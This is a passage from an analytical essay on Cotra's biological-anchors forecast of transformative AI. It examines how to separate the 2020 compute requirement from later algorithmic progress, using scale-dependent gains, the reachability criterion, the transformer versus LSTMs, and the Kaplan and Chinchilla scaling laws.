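In a footnote, Cotra counts any training run whose compute falls squarely within an anchor's range as a success for that anchor, whether or not it resembles the training she sketched. For example, a learning algorithm that had nothing in common with today's neural networks would count as a success for the medium-horizon anchor if it produced a transformative model using 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, even if the idea of a horizon did not apply to the algorithm.

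Each anchor is a range of compute, named for one way of arriving at that range. Their combined 90% is the probability that some method researchers already had in 2020, or could soon have found, would work with no more compute than the evolution anchor predicts. Someone who considers neural networks a dead end could accept that figure if they thought researchers could quickly find a replacement. The remaining 10% covers only the case where all such methods would fail or need more compute than that.

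Cotra's "2020 algorithms" include some that did not exist in 2020, because she allows for a few years of work on new architectures and optimisation techniques. The long-horizon anchor would therefore fail because of a fundamental limit on optimisation only if SGD failed along with every alternative that researchers could design in that time. If researchers could have replaced SGD by 2023, the replacement belongs in the 2020 requirement, but if the same replacement takes until 2033, it belongs in algorithmic progress, or in the residual if nothing would have worked without it. The classification depends on how long the research takes, which a forecaster has to guess for methods that nobody has invented yet.

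The estimates are also too coarse to tie the baseline specifically to 2020. Cotra acknowledged on AXRP that someone could have made most of the argument in 1950 or 1960, using an estimate of the brain's computing power and the theoretical result that data requirements grow roughly in proportion to model size. That person might have reached the same central estimate of the compute requirement, even though the algorithms of 1960 were far worse.

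She tried to correct for this by comparing current technologies with their natural counterparts, since today's cameras come closer to matching the eye than cameras did in 1960. She also made her distribution for model size so wide that shifting it by ten years' worth of algorithmic progress in either direction would not change the overall picture. This width makes the forecast less sensitive to errors in the baseline, but it also means the distribution barely distinguishes the methods of 2020 from those of 2010 or those researchers might have by 2030.

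The low-compute end of the distribution also involves new designs. Cotra told AXRP that the lifetime anchor in particular would require "a real break from how machine learning works", and that there was little time for that break to happen. In the report, she described two ways the anchor could prove correct. Researchers might need only a small model that uses perhaps a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and gets feedback every few seconds. Or they might build a brain-scale model that learns from far fewer examples than existing trends imply, perhaps by hard-coding things that babies may inherit, such as an intuitive grasp of physics and a readiness for language. She thought both were unlikely within two to five years.

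The genome anchor can also imply a new design. A brain-scale model with as few parameters as the genome has bytes would perform millions of FLOP per parameter each time it runs, compared with at most about 100 for a typical network. Cotra regarded such a model as a substantial step from machine learning towards ordinary programming, because researchers would have to supply much more specific knowledge. They would need to work out how the genome directs the growth of a brain, or invent something equally effective without that understanding. Even then, SGD might not be able to search such a compact space.

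She also had evidence that the genome anchor was too optimistic. Mice and humans have genomes of about the same size. If the number of parameters in a genome determined the cost of training, researchers could have trained a model to learn new video games as quickly as a person for $2 million to $3 million, compared with the $200 million she estimated for an ordinary network. Several attempts at this kind of learning had failed to produce a model that capable. She found another reading of the anchor more plausible, in which researchers train an ordinary network and the genome's size only limits how many training examples must be long. That reading needs no new architecture, so only part of the anchor's 10% depends on one.

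The 2020 requirement therefore depends on how soon researchers could find a new method. Suppose they eventually discover an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a child. If they could have found it within a few years of 2020, the lifetime anchor was right and the 2020 requirement was about 10²⁸ FLOP. If the discovery takes until 2035, the requirement with 2020 methods might have been the long-horizon anchor's 10³⁸ FLOP. The new algorithm would then reduce the requirement by ten orders of magnitude, but Cotra caps the total reduction for that anchor at four. From the evolution anchor, the reduction would be thirteen orders of magnitude, and the cap is five. Cotra's estimates thus give an early discovery some share of the lifetime anchor's 5% weight but exclude most of the benefit of a late one, even though researchers would have had an extra decade to look for it.

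## Can cheaper training and new methods be told apart consistently?

Cotra's scheme depends on telling inventions that reduce the compute needed for training from those that make a previously impossible training run possible. A forecaster could sort them by date, by the kind of work behind them, by how much compute they save, or by whether older methods could have reached the same result with enough compute.

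### Date of invention

The simplest rule is that the 2020 requirement includes everything researchers had by 2020, and anything later is algorithmic progress. This works well for the transformer, which dates from 2017. The 2020 requirement already includes it, so also counting it as progress after 2020 would count it twice.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to date. These models contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and use only a few at each step. Cotra mentions an example from 2020, GShard, so the idea was available at her starting date. But researchers later found better ways to choose the number of experts. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, cites one estimate of a sevenfold saving at 10²² FLOP and another of a twentyfold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP. The date rule does not determine how much of this saving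 to credit to the 2020 idea and how much to the later work.

An invention can also appear years before it becomes useful. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) classifies innovations by whether their benefits grow with compute. The classification depends on where researchers confirm the largest benefits, because they may first discover a method in small experiments that show little of its value.

Even with perfect dates, the rule would only separate the 2020 baseline from later work. Cotra's scheme also requires distinguishing a slightly better training schedule from a complete replacement for neural networks, but the rule would count both as progress after 2020.

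### Kind of work

Rohin Shah suggested a different dividing line in an online discussion of Cotra's report. He thought some "obscene" amount of compute would be enough to reach transformative AI with 2020 algorithms if researchers had the right data and did the necessary engineering. By engineering he meant "things more like hyperparameter tuning and less like inventing Transformers". Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as how much each update changes the parameters.

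Shah's rule is clear at the extremes he names, but the evolution anchor is hard to classify. He would count training neural networks by gradient descent in a simulated environment as scaling up 2020 algorithms, but not making random changes to a DNA-like string of parameters and keeping the ones that helped. Either approach might take 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the anchor could fall on either side of his line, depending on the method. Another participant in the discussion thought the evolution anchor, and arguably the medium-horizon and genome anchors too, described a search for new algorithms, whereas Shah counted all three neural-network anchors as scaling.

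Whether an innovation is a new algorithm or better tuning is also a poor guide to its effect. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without various innovations. Standard SGD needed 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW, a newer optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. This advantage barely changed with scale, and the paper cites another study that nearly eliminated it by tuning SGD more carefully. AdamW was a new algorithm, but in this case researchers could have got most of its benefit by tuning SGD.

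Conversely, a change close to tuning can have a large effect. In 2022, researchers revised the standard advice on how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data. The revision left the architecture and the learning algorithm unchanged, but according to Gundlach and colleagues, the compute it saves grows with scale, from very little at 10²⁰ FLOP to a factor of 3.7 at about 10²² FLOP.

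### Size of the saving

Cotra's definitions suggest classifying advances by how much they reduce compute, since she describes breakthroughs as reducing training compute from an "astronomically large" amount. Some cases are easy to classify this way. SwiGLU, a newer version of the formula that a network applies to its internal signals, is too small an advance to count as a breakthrough, since Gundlach and colleagues found that it reduced compute by a factor of 1.17. A method that reduced the medium-horizon requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to 10²⁴ would obviously count.

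To apply the rule between these extremes, a forecaster needs a common measure. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new method's performance. They start with two models that both use training compute C, one with the improvement and one without, and compare their performance. They then estimate C′, the compute that the old method would need to match the improved model:

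**Compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C**

If the old method would need five times as much compute to match the new one, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues used this measure to compare improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. They relied on published results, so many of their figures are lower bounds.

The gain from a single technique can vary widely between tasks. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further on human demonstrations and preferences, which took about 0.3% of the original training compute. InstructGPT followed instructions so much better than GPT-3 that Davidson and colleagues put the gain above 3,900, but on many other language benchmarks there was no gain. Under a rule based on the size of the gain, InstructGPT would count as a breakthrough or a minor refinement depending on the benchmark.

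The gain from an innovation can also depend on which other improvements are present. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the innovations that distinguish a modern transformer from an older network called an LSTM, which predicted a 21.7-fold total gain. When they compared the two models directly, the gain was only 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T's engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts are designed for a different engine. Removing one innovation at a time can therefore exaggerate its contribution.

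The most serious problem for Cotra's model is that the gain from a technique can depend on the amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain at the scale used in the paper that introduced the technique, but noted that some techniques help larger models more. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute, so one technique can have a different gain at each scale.

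### How gains change with scale

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Some error is unavoidable because no model can predict every word, so researchers often subtract this floor and study the remaining "reducible" loss. Suppose that the reducible loss falls with training compute according to a simple power law:

**L = A × (C / 10¹⁷)^−β**

L is the reducible loss, C is training compute in FLOP, A is the reducible loss at 10¹⁷ FLOP, and β sets how quickly L falls as C grows. If β is 0.05, using ten times as much compute lowers the reducible loss by about 11%. A new method could improve on this curve by lowering A, raising β or lowering the irreducible loss.

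A lower A gives the same gain at every scale. To match it, the old method would have to increase its compute by a factor of:

**Gain = (old A / new A)^(1/β)**

If the new method lowers A by 5%, and β is 0.05 for both methods, the gain is (1/0.95)²⁰, or about 2.8, whether the training run uses 10²¹ FLOP or 10³⁷.

Now suppose that both methods have an A of 1, but the new method raises β from 0.05 to 0.06. To find the gain, set the two losses equal:

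**(C′ / 10¹⁷)^−0.05 = (C / 10¹⁷)^−0.06**

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives:

**Gain = (C / 10¹⁷)^0.2**

This gain is scale-dependent, meaning it changes with the amount of compute used. It is a factor of about 6 at 10²¹ FLOP, 40 at 10²⁵ and 630 at 10³¹. The new method is worse than the old one below 10¹⁷ FLOP. At 10¹⁵, it needs about 2.5 times as much compute to reach the same loss, so researchers who tested it only on small models might abandon it.

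Finally, suppose that both methods have an A of 1 and a β of 0.05, but the old method's loss can never fall below a floor that is 0.1 higher than the new method's. This can happen because a method may have limitations beyond the randomness of the data. For example, a model that can read only the last ten words will never learn to use information from the previous page, however large it is. The compute that the old method needs to match the new one is:

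**C′ = 10¹⁷ × [(C / 10¹⁷)^−0.05 − 0.1]^−20**

As the new method's loss approaches the old method's floor, the term in square brackets approaches zero and C′ grows without limit. The new method reaches that floor at 10³⁷ FLOP, and from that point on no amount of compute would let the old method match its loss.

| What the new method changes | Gain at 10²¹ FLOP | At 10²⁵ | At 10³¹ | At 10³⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
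| Lowers A by 5% | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Raises β from 0.05 to 0.06 | 6 | 40 | 630 | 10,000 |
| Lowers the floor by 0.1 | 30 | 330 | 1.1 million | Infinite |

These numbers are illustrative, but exponents seem to differ between real methods. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers.

No fixed threshold for a breakthrough can classify the last two rows of the table consistently. If a breakthrough is defined as a hundredfold saving in compute, the change in exponent is an incremental improvement at 10²⁵ FLOP and a breakthrough at 10³¹ FLOP. A different threshold would only change the scale at which the classification switches.

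The table's columns give the new method's compute, but Cotra's model needs the gain at the old method's scale. If the old method would need 10³¹ FLOP, changing the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06 reduces the requirement to about 5 × 10²⁸, a factor of about 215 rather than 630. The factor rises to about 800 for the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, 3,200 for the long-horizon anchor's 10³⁸ and 10,000 for the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹.

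### Reachability

The remaining rule depends on whether the old method could have reached the result with any amount of compute. If it could, the new method only reduced the compute needed for training. If the old method levels off before reaching the target, the new method made the result possible. The ten-word model is easy to classify under this rule. Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute-equivalent gain is undefined when the old method can't reach the target, or informally that the old method would need "infinite" compute.

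Taken literally, this rule would count almost nothing as a new method. Shah argued that a faithful simulation of a world like ours, with bacteria in it, would eventually produce general intelligence if it ran for billions of simulated years. He thought this would take vastly more than the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP, and that nobody knows how to set up such a simulation. But if "any amount of compute" includes this much, brute force can eventually reach transformative AI, and every invention only reduces the compute needed.

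That conclusion doesn't help with a forecast for this century, because a method that needs 10⁶⁰ FLOP and one that can never work both have zero probability of success by 2100. The rule therefore needs an upper limit on compute. Cotra has one in practice, because she assigns all requirements above what any anchor predicts, finite or not, to the residual.

With a limit in place, the rule gives a definite answer if the forecaster knows the old method's curve. The difficulty is that measurements at today's scales may not reveal whether a curve has a floor. Consider two made-up curves:

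- One falls towards a floor: **loss = 0.1 + (C / 10¹⁷)^−0.05**
- The other has no floor but falls more slowly: **loss = 1.1 × (C / 10¹⁷)^−0.0437**

These curves differ by less than 1% between 10¹⁷ and 10²³ FLOP, a gap that ordinary differences in data or training settings could hide. Yet the curve without a floor reaches a loss of 0.1 at about 10⁴¹ FLOP, while the curve with a floor never reaches it. If transformative AI required a loss of 0.1, the curve without a floor would put the old method at the evolution anchor, and the other would put it in the residual.

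Extrapolation is unreliable even without the question of floors. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithms had become 3,360 times more efficient by 2023, mainly by extending their measured curves to about 10²² FLOP. When they changed the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Cotra's medium-horizon median is twelve orders of magnitude above 10²² FLOP.

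### What a halving time can represent

A halving time assumes that the requirement falls by the same factor each year, whatever its size. If the 2020 requirement is R and the halving time is T years, the requirement after n years is:

**R × 2^(−n/T)**

Steady improvements to A fit this formula exactly. Each one multiplies the requirement by the same factor whether the target needs 10²¹ or 10³⁷ FLOP, so a rate measured on small models also applies to large ones.

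Changes in exponent fit a halving time less well. For a target that needs 10³¹ FLOP with the old method, raising the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06 lowers the requirement once, by a factor of 215, when researchers discover the new method, and the requirement then stays constant until their next discovery. A steady series of such discoveries could still look like a halving time, but each anchor would need its own rate, because the same discoveries reduce the requirement by a larger factor for anchors that need more compute.

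Cotra's model has some of this flexibility, because her more demanding anchors generally have faster progress and higher caps. Scale-dependent gains would produce a similar pattern, but she gave a different reason in an AXRP interview (Filan, 2021). She assumed that paths that already required little compute had less room to improve.

If the old method's floor is above the target, no amount of compute lets it reach the target. No halving time can represent the change to a method with a low enough floor, because halving an infinite compute requirement leaves it infinite. This case has to go into the residual, with some chance each year that researchers find such a method.

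Scale-dependent gains can also distort measurements of the trend. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a gain of (C / 10¹⁷)^0.2 rises by about 33% a year as developers train larger models. Someone comparing each year's best model with the old method would conclude that algorithms were halving compute requirements every two and a half years, even if nobody had invented anything since the change in exponent. That conclusion would be wrong in Cotra's model, because the target is fixed and the invention reduces the compute needed to reach it only once.

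The apparent rate of algorithmic progress depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use more compute each year but the same algorithm. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so the rate of progress measured against ordinary transformers is zero.

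The reported halving time therefore depends on the compute level at which efficiency is measured. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, Forethought calculates that algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 if compute grew as it did historically, but only 155-fold if it stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. These figures imply halving times of about 7 and 13 months. Even at 10¹⁸ FLOP, most of the gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, so the halving time would be much longer without it.

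There is evidence against a large role for exponents. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the pretraining study by Ho and his co-authors, also fitted models in which the exponents could change over time. The estimated changes were very small, and the study concludes that they contributed little compared with ordinary efficiency improvements. The study covers many real language models, but it has to infer the effect of algorithms from systems that differ in several ways at once. Gundlach and colleagues controlled the comparison by training both architectures themselves, but their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters. Their experiments therefore give stronger evidence that exponents can differ than they do about the size of the gain at the frontier.

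### Two ways to record the same progress

The boundary between the two terms matters because putting an invention in one rather than the other changes the forecast, even when both versions give the same median date.

One forecast might put the 2020 requirement at 10³⁴ FLOP and have it halve every two years. Another might be more pessimistic about 2020 methods and more optimistic about research, with a requirement of 10³⁷ FLOP that halves every year. By 2040, the requirement would have halved 10 times in the first forecast and 20 times in the second, bringing both to about 10³¹ FLOP. In 2030, though, it would be about 3 × 10³² FLOP in the first and 10³⁴ FLOP in the second.

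To turn these into probabilities, suppose that the largest affordable training run in 2040 is also 10³¹ FLOP, and that this amount grows 1.9-fold a year, as Cotra's price and spending trends imply before they level off. Suppose also that the uncertainty in each requirement is lognormal, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

| Year | Largest affordable run (FLOP) | Requirement in the 10³⁴ forecast | Chance it is affordable | Requirement in the 10³⁷ forecast | Chance it is affordable |
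|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10³² | 8% | 10³⁴ | 3% |
| 2040 | 10³¹ | 10³¹ | 50% | 10³¹ | 50% |
| 2050 | 5 × 10³³ | 3 × 10²⁹ | 92% | 9 × 10²⁷ | 97% |

Both forecasts have a median of 2040, but the probability of an affordable training run by 2030 is more than twice as high in the 10³⁴ forecast. That difference could matter more than the median to someone deciding how urgently to prepare.

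The two forecasts also respond differently to new information. If algorithmic progress stops in 2030 while budgets keep growing at the same rate, the 10³⁴ forecast moves from 2040 to about 2046, and the 10³⁷ forecast, which assumes more algorithmic progress, moves to about 2051. If instead developers can afford ten times more compute than expected in every year, the 10³⁴ forecast moves 2.4 years earlier and the 10³⁷ forecast moves 1.7 years earlier.

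If someone eventually trains a transformative model in 2040 with 10³¹ FLOP, that will not show which forecast was right. The observation gives one equation with two unknowns, the 2020 requirement R and the halving time T:

**R × 2^(−20/T) = 10³¹**

A larger R with a shorter T satisfies it as well as a smaller R with a longer T. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would also need to know how much compute the 2020 methods would have used, or how fast the requirement was falling at that scale. Developers have little reason to find out by doing a very expensive training run with outdated methods.

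Cotra's caps rule out some of these combinations. The 10³⁷ forecast requires a total reduction of six orders of magnitude by 2040, but her highest cap allows only five.

Even without a cap, raising the requirement can delay the forecast more than the forecaster intends. A forecaster who expects SGD to fail might raise the requirement from 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ FLOP but leave the halving time at two years. The requirement in 2040 is then 10³⁴ FLOP instead of 10³¹, and the median moves to about 2047. The forecaster may have meant only that researchers would have to replace SGD, but in the model, training now takes a thousand times more compute in every future year, even after researchers find a replacement. To avoid this, anyone who raises the requirement because of a flaw in current methods also has to estimate how soon researchers will fix it.

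### The base year

These calculations assume that the 2020 requirement describes the methods of 2020. But Cotra acknowledged that someone could have made most of her argument decades earlier. Her central estimate for the brain depends on how often synapses fire (about once a second) and how much computation each firing performs (the equivalent of one to ten FLOP), not on the state of AI research.

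Shah uses the example of 1980 to show why the brain estimate needs an adjustment. Without one, the 1980 and 2020 requirements would be the same, but they should be related by:

**2020 requirement = 1980 requirement × reduction from 40 years of progress**

If both requirements are equal, the reduction factor is 1, which means algorithms made no progress in forty years. A model that then projects rapid progress after 2020 is inconsistent.

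Cotra compares current technologies with their natural counterparts to avoid this. She told Filan that human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse, which raises the estimate. A transformative model would not have to do everything a brain does, which lowers the estimate by about one order of magnitude. Together, these adjustments put her estimate for the model one order of magnitude above the brain.

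In principle, this makes the estimate depend on when it is made, because a comparison in 1980 would have shown a wider gap between human designs and nature. If algorithmic progress had halved the training requirement every two years since 1980, the requirement would have fallen a millionfold by 2020. In Cotra's formula, training compute rises with about the 1.8th power of the model's computation, so a millionfold reduction in the former corresponds to a reduction by a factor of about 2,200 in the latter. A forecaster in 1980 should therefore have centred the estimate of the model's computation on about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per subjective second, more than four orders of magnitude above the brain's.

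Probably no one in 1980 could have derived that number from comparisons with nature. Shah describes an analysis by Paul Christiano that found human designs to be two to three orders of magnitude worse than natural ones in energy use, so even today the comparison is uncertain by a factor of ten. The answer also depends on what one measures. Cotra told Filan that solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to make. Progress in cameras or solar panels is also weak evidence of how fast learning algorithms improved over the same period.

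Cotra's estimates of past progress are also hard to reconcile. She told Filan that if she had built the model in 1960, she would have assumed that progress would reduce the compute needed for training by one to three orders of magnitude by the time of the interview. Her halving times of 2 to 3.5 years imply a reduction of five to nine orders of magnitude over 60 years. Her caps would lower that figure, but on some anchors they would then have left little or no room for further progress after 2020.

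Her adjustment is probably good enough for small errors in the base year. If her estimate actually describes the methods of 2010, then with a halving time of two years, the true 2020 requirement would be about 32 times lower. At the rates in the table above, training would become affordable less than four years earlier. This supports her view that a ten-year error would not change the overall picture. If the estimate described the methods of 1980, training would become affordable about 14 years earlier.

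The adjustment for the quality of human algorithms also leaves out the evolution anchor, because Cotra assumes these algorithms are barely better than natural selection. If that was true in 2020, it must also have been true in 1980, so forty years of algorithmic progress did not lower the anchor's requirement. Yet she assumes that from 2020 onwards, algorithmic progress will halve this requirement every two years.

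### A usable rule

Reachability is the best of the four rules because it corresponds to a real difference in the model. A new method lowers a finite compute requirement if the old method can reach the target, and otherwise creates a chance of success where there was none. The other rules can count an invention as part of the yearly trend even when the old method would have failed however cheap training became.

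To apply the rule, a forecaster has to specify a reference method, a level of performance and an upper limit on compute. With Cotra's anchors, the limit could be the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP. If the reference method would reach the target below that limit, an invention counts as cheaper training, and the forecaster should use its gain at the amount of compute the reference method would need for that target. If not, the invention is a way to reach the target in a case covered by the residual. The reference method has to stay the same, since changing the comparison can change the rate of progress from 63% to zero.

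The main drawback is that the classification depends on an extrapolation that nobody is likely to test. The two curves that agree to within 1% up to 10²³ FLOP would lead to opposite classifications. A forecaster can assign a probability to each curve, but then the invention belongs partly in the trend and partly in the residual, and the forecast has to reflect both possibilities without counting the full benefit twice.

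The answer also depends on how demanding transformative AI turns out to be. If a transformative model needs 10³¹ FLOP with the new method that has the lower floor, the old method would need about 10³⁷, so the invention cuts training compute by a factor of about a million. If the model needs 10³⁷ FLOP with the new method, the old method could never produce it. The forecaster therefore has to classify the invention separately for each hypothesis about how demanding transformative AI is, and may have to reclassify it whenever a larger experiment changes the fitted curves.

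## Where do transformers and scaling laws fall?

The transformer is a good test of these rules because researchers have measured it against the networks it replaced. Before 2017, most neural language models were recurrent networks, usually long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and updates a fixed-size summary after each word, so it can use earlier words only through that summary. A transformer keeps the earlier words available and calculates how relevant each one is to the current word, which is called attention. During training, it can also process every word of a passage at once, which suits modern chips. This shortens training without reducing the number of FLOP, so studies that count FLOP leave out this speedup.

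Cotra's 2020 estimate of the compute requirement already takes the transformer into account. The transformer still affects the forecast, because a historical trend in algorithmic progress that includes it may be too fast for the years that follow.

### How much of the trend was the transformer?

The 2024 pretraining study by Ho and colleagues implies that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where that gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues began by testing individual components on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters.

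Most components made little difference. A newer way of representing word order raised efficiency by 44%, and newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate raised it by less than 5%. The largest gain, 87%, came from moving a step that rescales the network's internal signals from after each block of computation to before it. Reversing four improvements at once produced a "Retro" transformer that needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the version that kept them, although the separate gains multiply to 3.55. Even with published estimates for untested innovations included, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

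They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes to see whether the gap between them widened with scale. In an earlier version of their results, the LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4. The Retro transformer's scaling exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093 and well above the LSTM's 0.067. The higher exponent therefore came with the original transformer, not with later refinements.

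The fitted curves imply roughly this breakdown of their 3,360-fold total gain by 2023:

| Change | Gain at about 10²² FLOP | Does the gain grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to original transformer | 350× | Strongly |
| Better division of the budget between model size and data | 3.7× | Yes |
| Later refinements to the transformer | 2.6× | Slightly |

On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the better division of the budget make up almost nine-tenths of the 3,360, which in turn makes up about four-fifths of the 22,000. That leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it comes from better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and many small innovations they didn't examine. The 22,000 may also be too high. They cite an analysis by Parker Whitfill, who found that the estimate could fall by a factor of ten, leaving nothing to explain, after correcting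 for the tendency of models with better algorithms to use more compute.

The 2024 study estimated the gain from the transformer at about 60-fold. Forethought reports that the LSTM and transformer curves imply a 91-fold gain at the compute used for the first transformers in 2017. These figures are fairly close, so the main disagreement is about how much the gain grew as developers trained larger models.

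The paper's weak point is how far it extrapolates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author also led the 2024 study, points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the paper's first version drew conclusions about training runs of 10²³ FLOP. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. The LSTM results also depend on settings that few researchers have studied at this scale. For example, turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. With better settings, the LSTM's exponent might be closer to the transformer's.

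Other studies give mixed support. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found that transformers also scale better than LSTMs on speech, and Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found that several architectures, including a transformer-LSTM hybrid, differed little in how they improved with more data. Epoch AI accepts that scale-dependent gains explain an important part of measured progress, but thinks better training data also explains much of it. Capabilities improved over the year before its post even though training compute grew little, which is hard to attribute to methods whose benefits depend on more compute.

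### A forecast from 2012 or 2016

The fitted curves give a rough idea of how much difference the transformer would have made to a model like Cotra's built in 2016, when LSTMs were standard. This assumes that language-model loss can stand in for progress towards transformative AI. The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods. An LSTM would need about 5 × 10⁴¹ FLOP to match the loss of an original transformer trained with that much compute. For the short-horizon anchor's 10³¹ FLOP, the LSTM would need about 10³⁷ FLOP.

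With the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP as the upper limit, the transformer's classification under the reachability rule depends on which anchor is right. Under the short-horizon anchor, it reduces training compute by a factor of about a million. Under the medium-horizon anchor, it makes an otherwise infeasible training run feasible. The classification is also sensitive to the LSTM's exponent. Raising that exponent enough to close a quarter of the gap, while keeping the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, lowers the medium-horizon figure from 5 × 10⁴¹ to about 5 × 10³⁹ FLOP, and the transformer would then count as a reduction in training compute under both anchors.

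A forecaster in 2016 would probably have missed all this. Cotra uses one range of FLOP per parameter for all typical networks, including recurrent ones, so her brain-based formula would have given much the same requirement for LSTMs as for transformers. If the requirement halved every two years, the 2016 forecast for 2020 would have been a quarter of Cotra's own figure. On these curves, however, the LSTM requirement was ten million times higher than the transformer requirement.

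Comparing the models of 2016 with animals would not have revealed how much worse LSTMs scale than transformers. At the scales researchers could test, the LSTMs' disadvantage was at most a factor of tens, and nobody had a transformer to compare them with. The gap reaches seven orders of magnitude only when extrapolated to brain-sized models.

Using 2012 as the base year barely changes the size of the transformer's contribution, because Gundlach and colleagues chose a generic LSTM that researchers could have built then. But the base year does affect whether the baseline includes the transformer. Cotra's baseline allows for about two to five years of design work, so a 2016 baseline extends to between 2018 and 2021 and includes the transformer. A 2012 baseline extends to between 2014 and 2017, so the transformer arrives at the very end of that period or just after it. Under a strict reading of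 Cotra's definition, a forecaster in 2016 should have estimated the compute needed for training with an architecture that nobody had published yet.

That may be more reasonable than it sounds. Forethought argues that scale-dependent methods become easier to discover as compute grows, because their advantage becomes easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM a hundredfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests a related explanation, that researchers developed methods suited to large training runs because they expected to keep scaling up. It adds that researchers with a fixed amount of compute might instead find better methods for small runs.

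On either account, someone in 2016 who expected training budgets to grow quickly had some reason to expect new methods that used them well. Cotra's rule projects spending and algorithmic progress separately, so it leaves out this link. If spending stalls, the rule delays the forecast only because the budget is smaller, although the lack of compute could also slow the discovery of methods that work best at large scale.

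### What remains after 2020

A model that uses 2020 as its base year needs the rate at which algorithms improve on 2020 transformers. The 2012–2023 trend includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, so a forecaster who projects it forward assumes that researchers will keep making discoveries comparable to the transformer.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* summarises improvements to the core learning algorithm as the transformer, "plus another maybe 10×" since 2018. A tenfold gain over about eight years means the compute requirement halved roughly every 2.4 years. This is within Cotra's range of 2 to 3.5 years, which looks far too slow compared with estimates that include the transformer. But the figure of 10 is an impression, and mixture-of-experts models alone might account for most of that gain, or for more than all of it, if the larger estimates of their benefits are right.

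It also leaves out better data and most of what developers do after pretraining. Epoch AI includes both in its best guess of about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Cotra's rate may therefore have been reasonable for architectures and optimisers but too low for all improvements combined. A forecaster who uses a faster rate after 2020 has to justify it mainly with data and post-training.

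### Scaling laws

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss changes as researchers add parameters, data or compute. They are knowledge about training methods rather than new methods, but they can reduce the compute needed for training, as a new architecture can, because developers can use them to allocate their budgets better.

Kaplan and co-authors at OpenAI published the most influential early scaling laws in 2020. *Scaling laws*, a set of University of Maryland lecture slides, lists their main findings. Performance depended strongly on scale and only weakly on the network's shape, and larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same loss. They advised developers to spend most extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much data.

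In 2022, Hoffmann and co-authors at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute. They used this rule to train a model, Chinchilla, on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and researchers often name the rule after the model.

The earlier advice was wrong because of how Kaplan and co-authors ran and analysed their experiments. The University of Maryland slides attribute the error to using the same learning-rate schedule for training runs of every length. Gundlach and colleagues cite later studies that point to small models, a fixed-length warm-up period, and not counting the parameters that represent individual words. Developers in 2020 could have divided their compute budgets correctly without inventing anything.

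This research affects Cotra's model through α, the exponent that sets how fast the data requirement grows with parameter count. Kaplan's advice on dividing a compute budget implies an α of 0.37. The same paper also estimated how much data a model needs to avoid overfitting, which gave 0.74, and much of the theoretical literature suggested 1. Chinchilla implies 1, so the central value of about 0.8 in Cotra's report was already much closer to Chinchilla's value than to the one implied by the advice developers were following.

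### How Chinchilla can count twice

Chinchilla can make the forecast earlier or later, depending on what the forecaster holds fixed. Hoffmann and co-authors summarised their results with an equation for a model's loss:

**L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28**

Training a transformer with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. Training a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, Cotra's central estimate, on 10¹³ tokens would therefore take about 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

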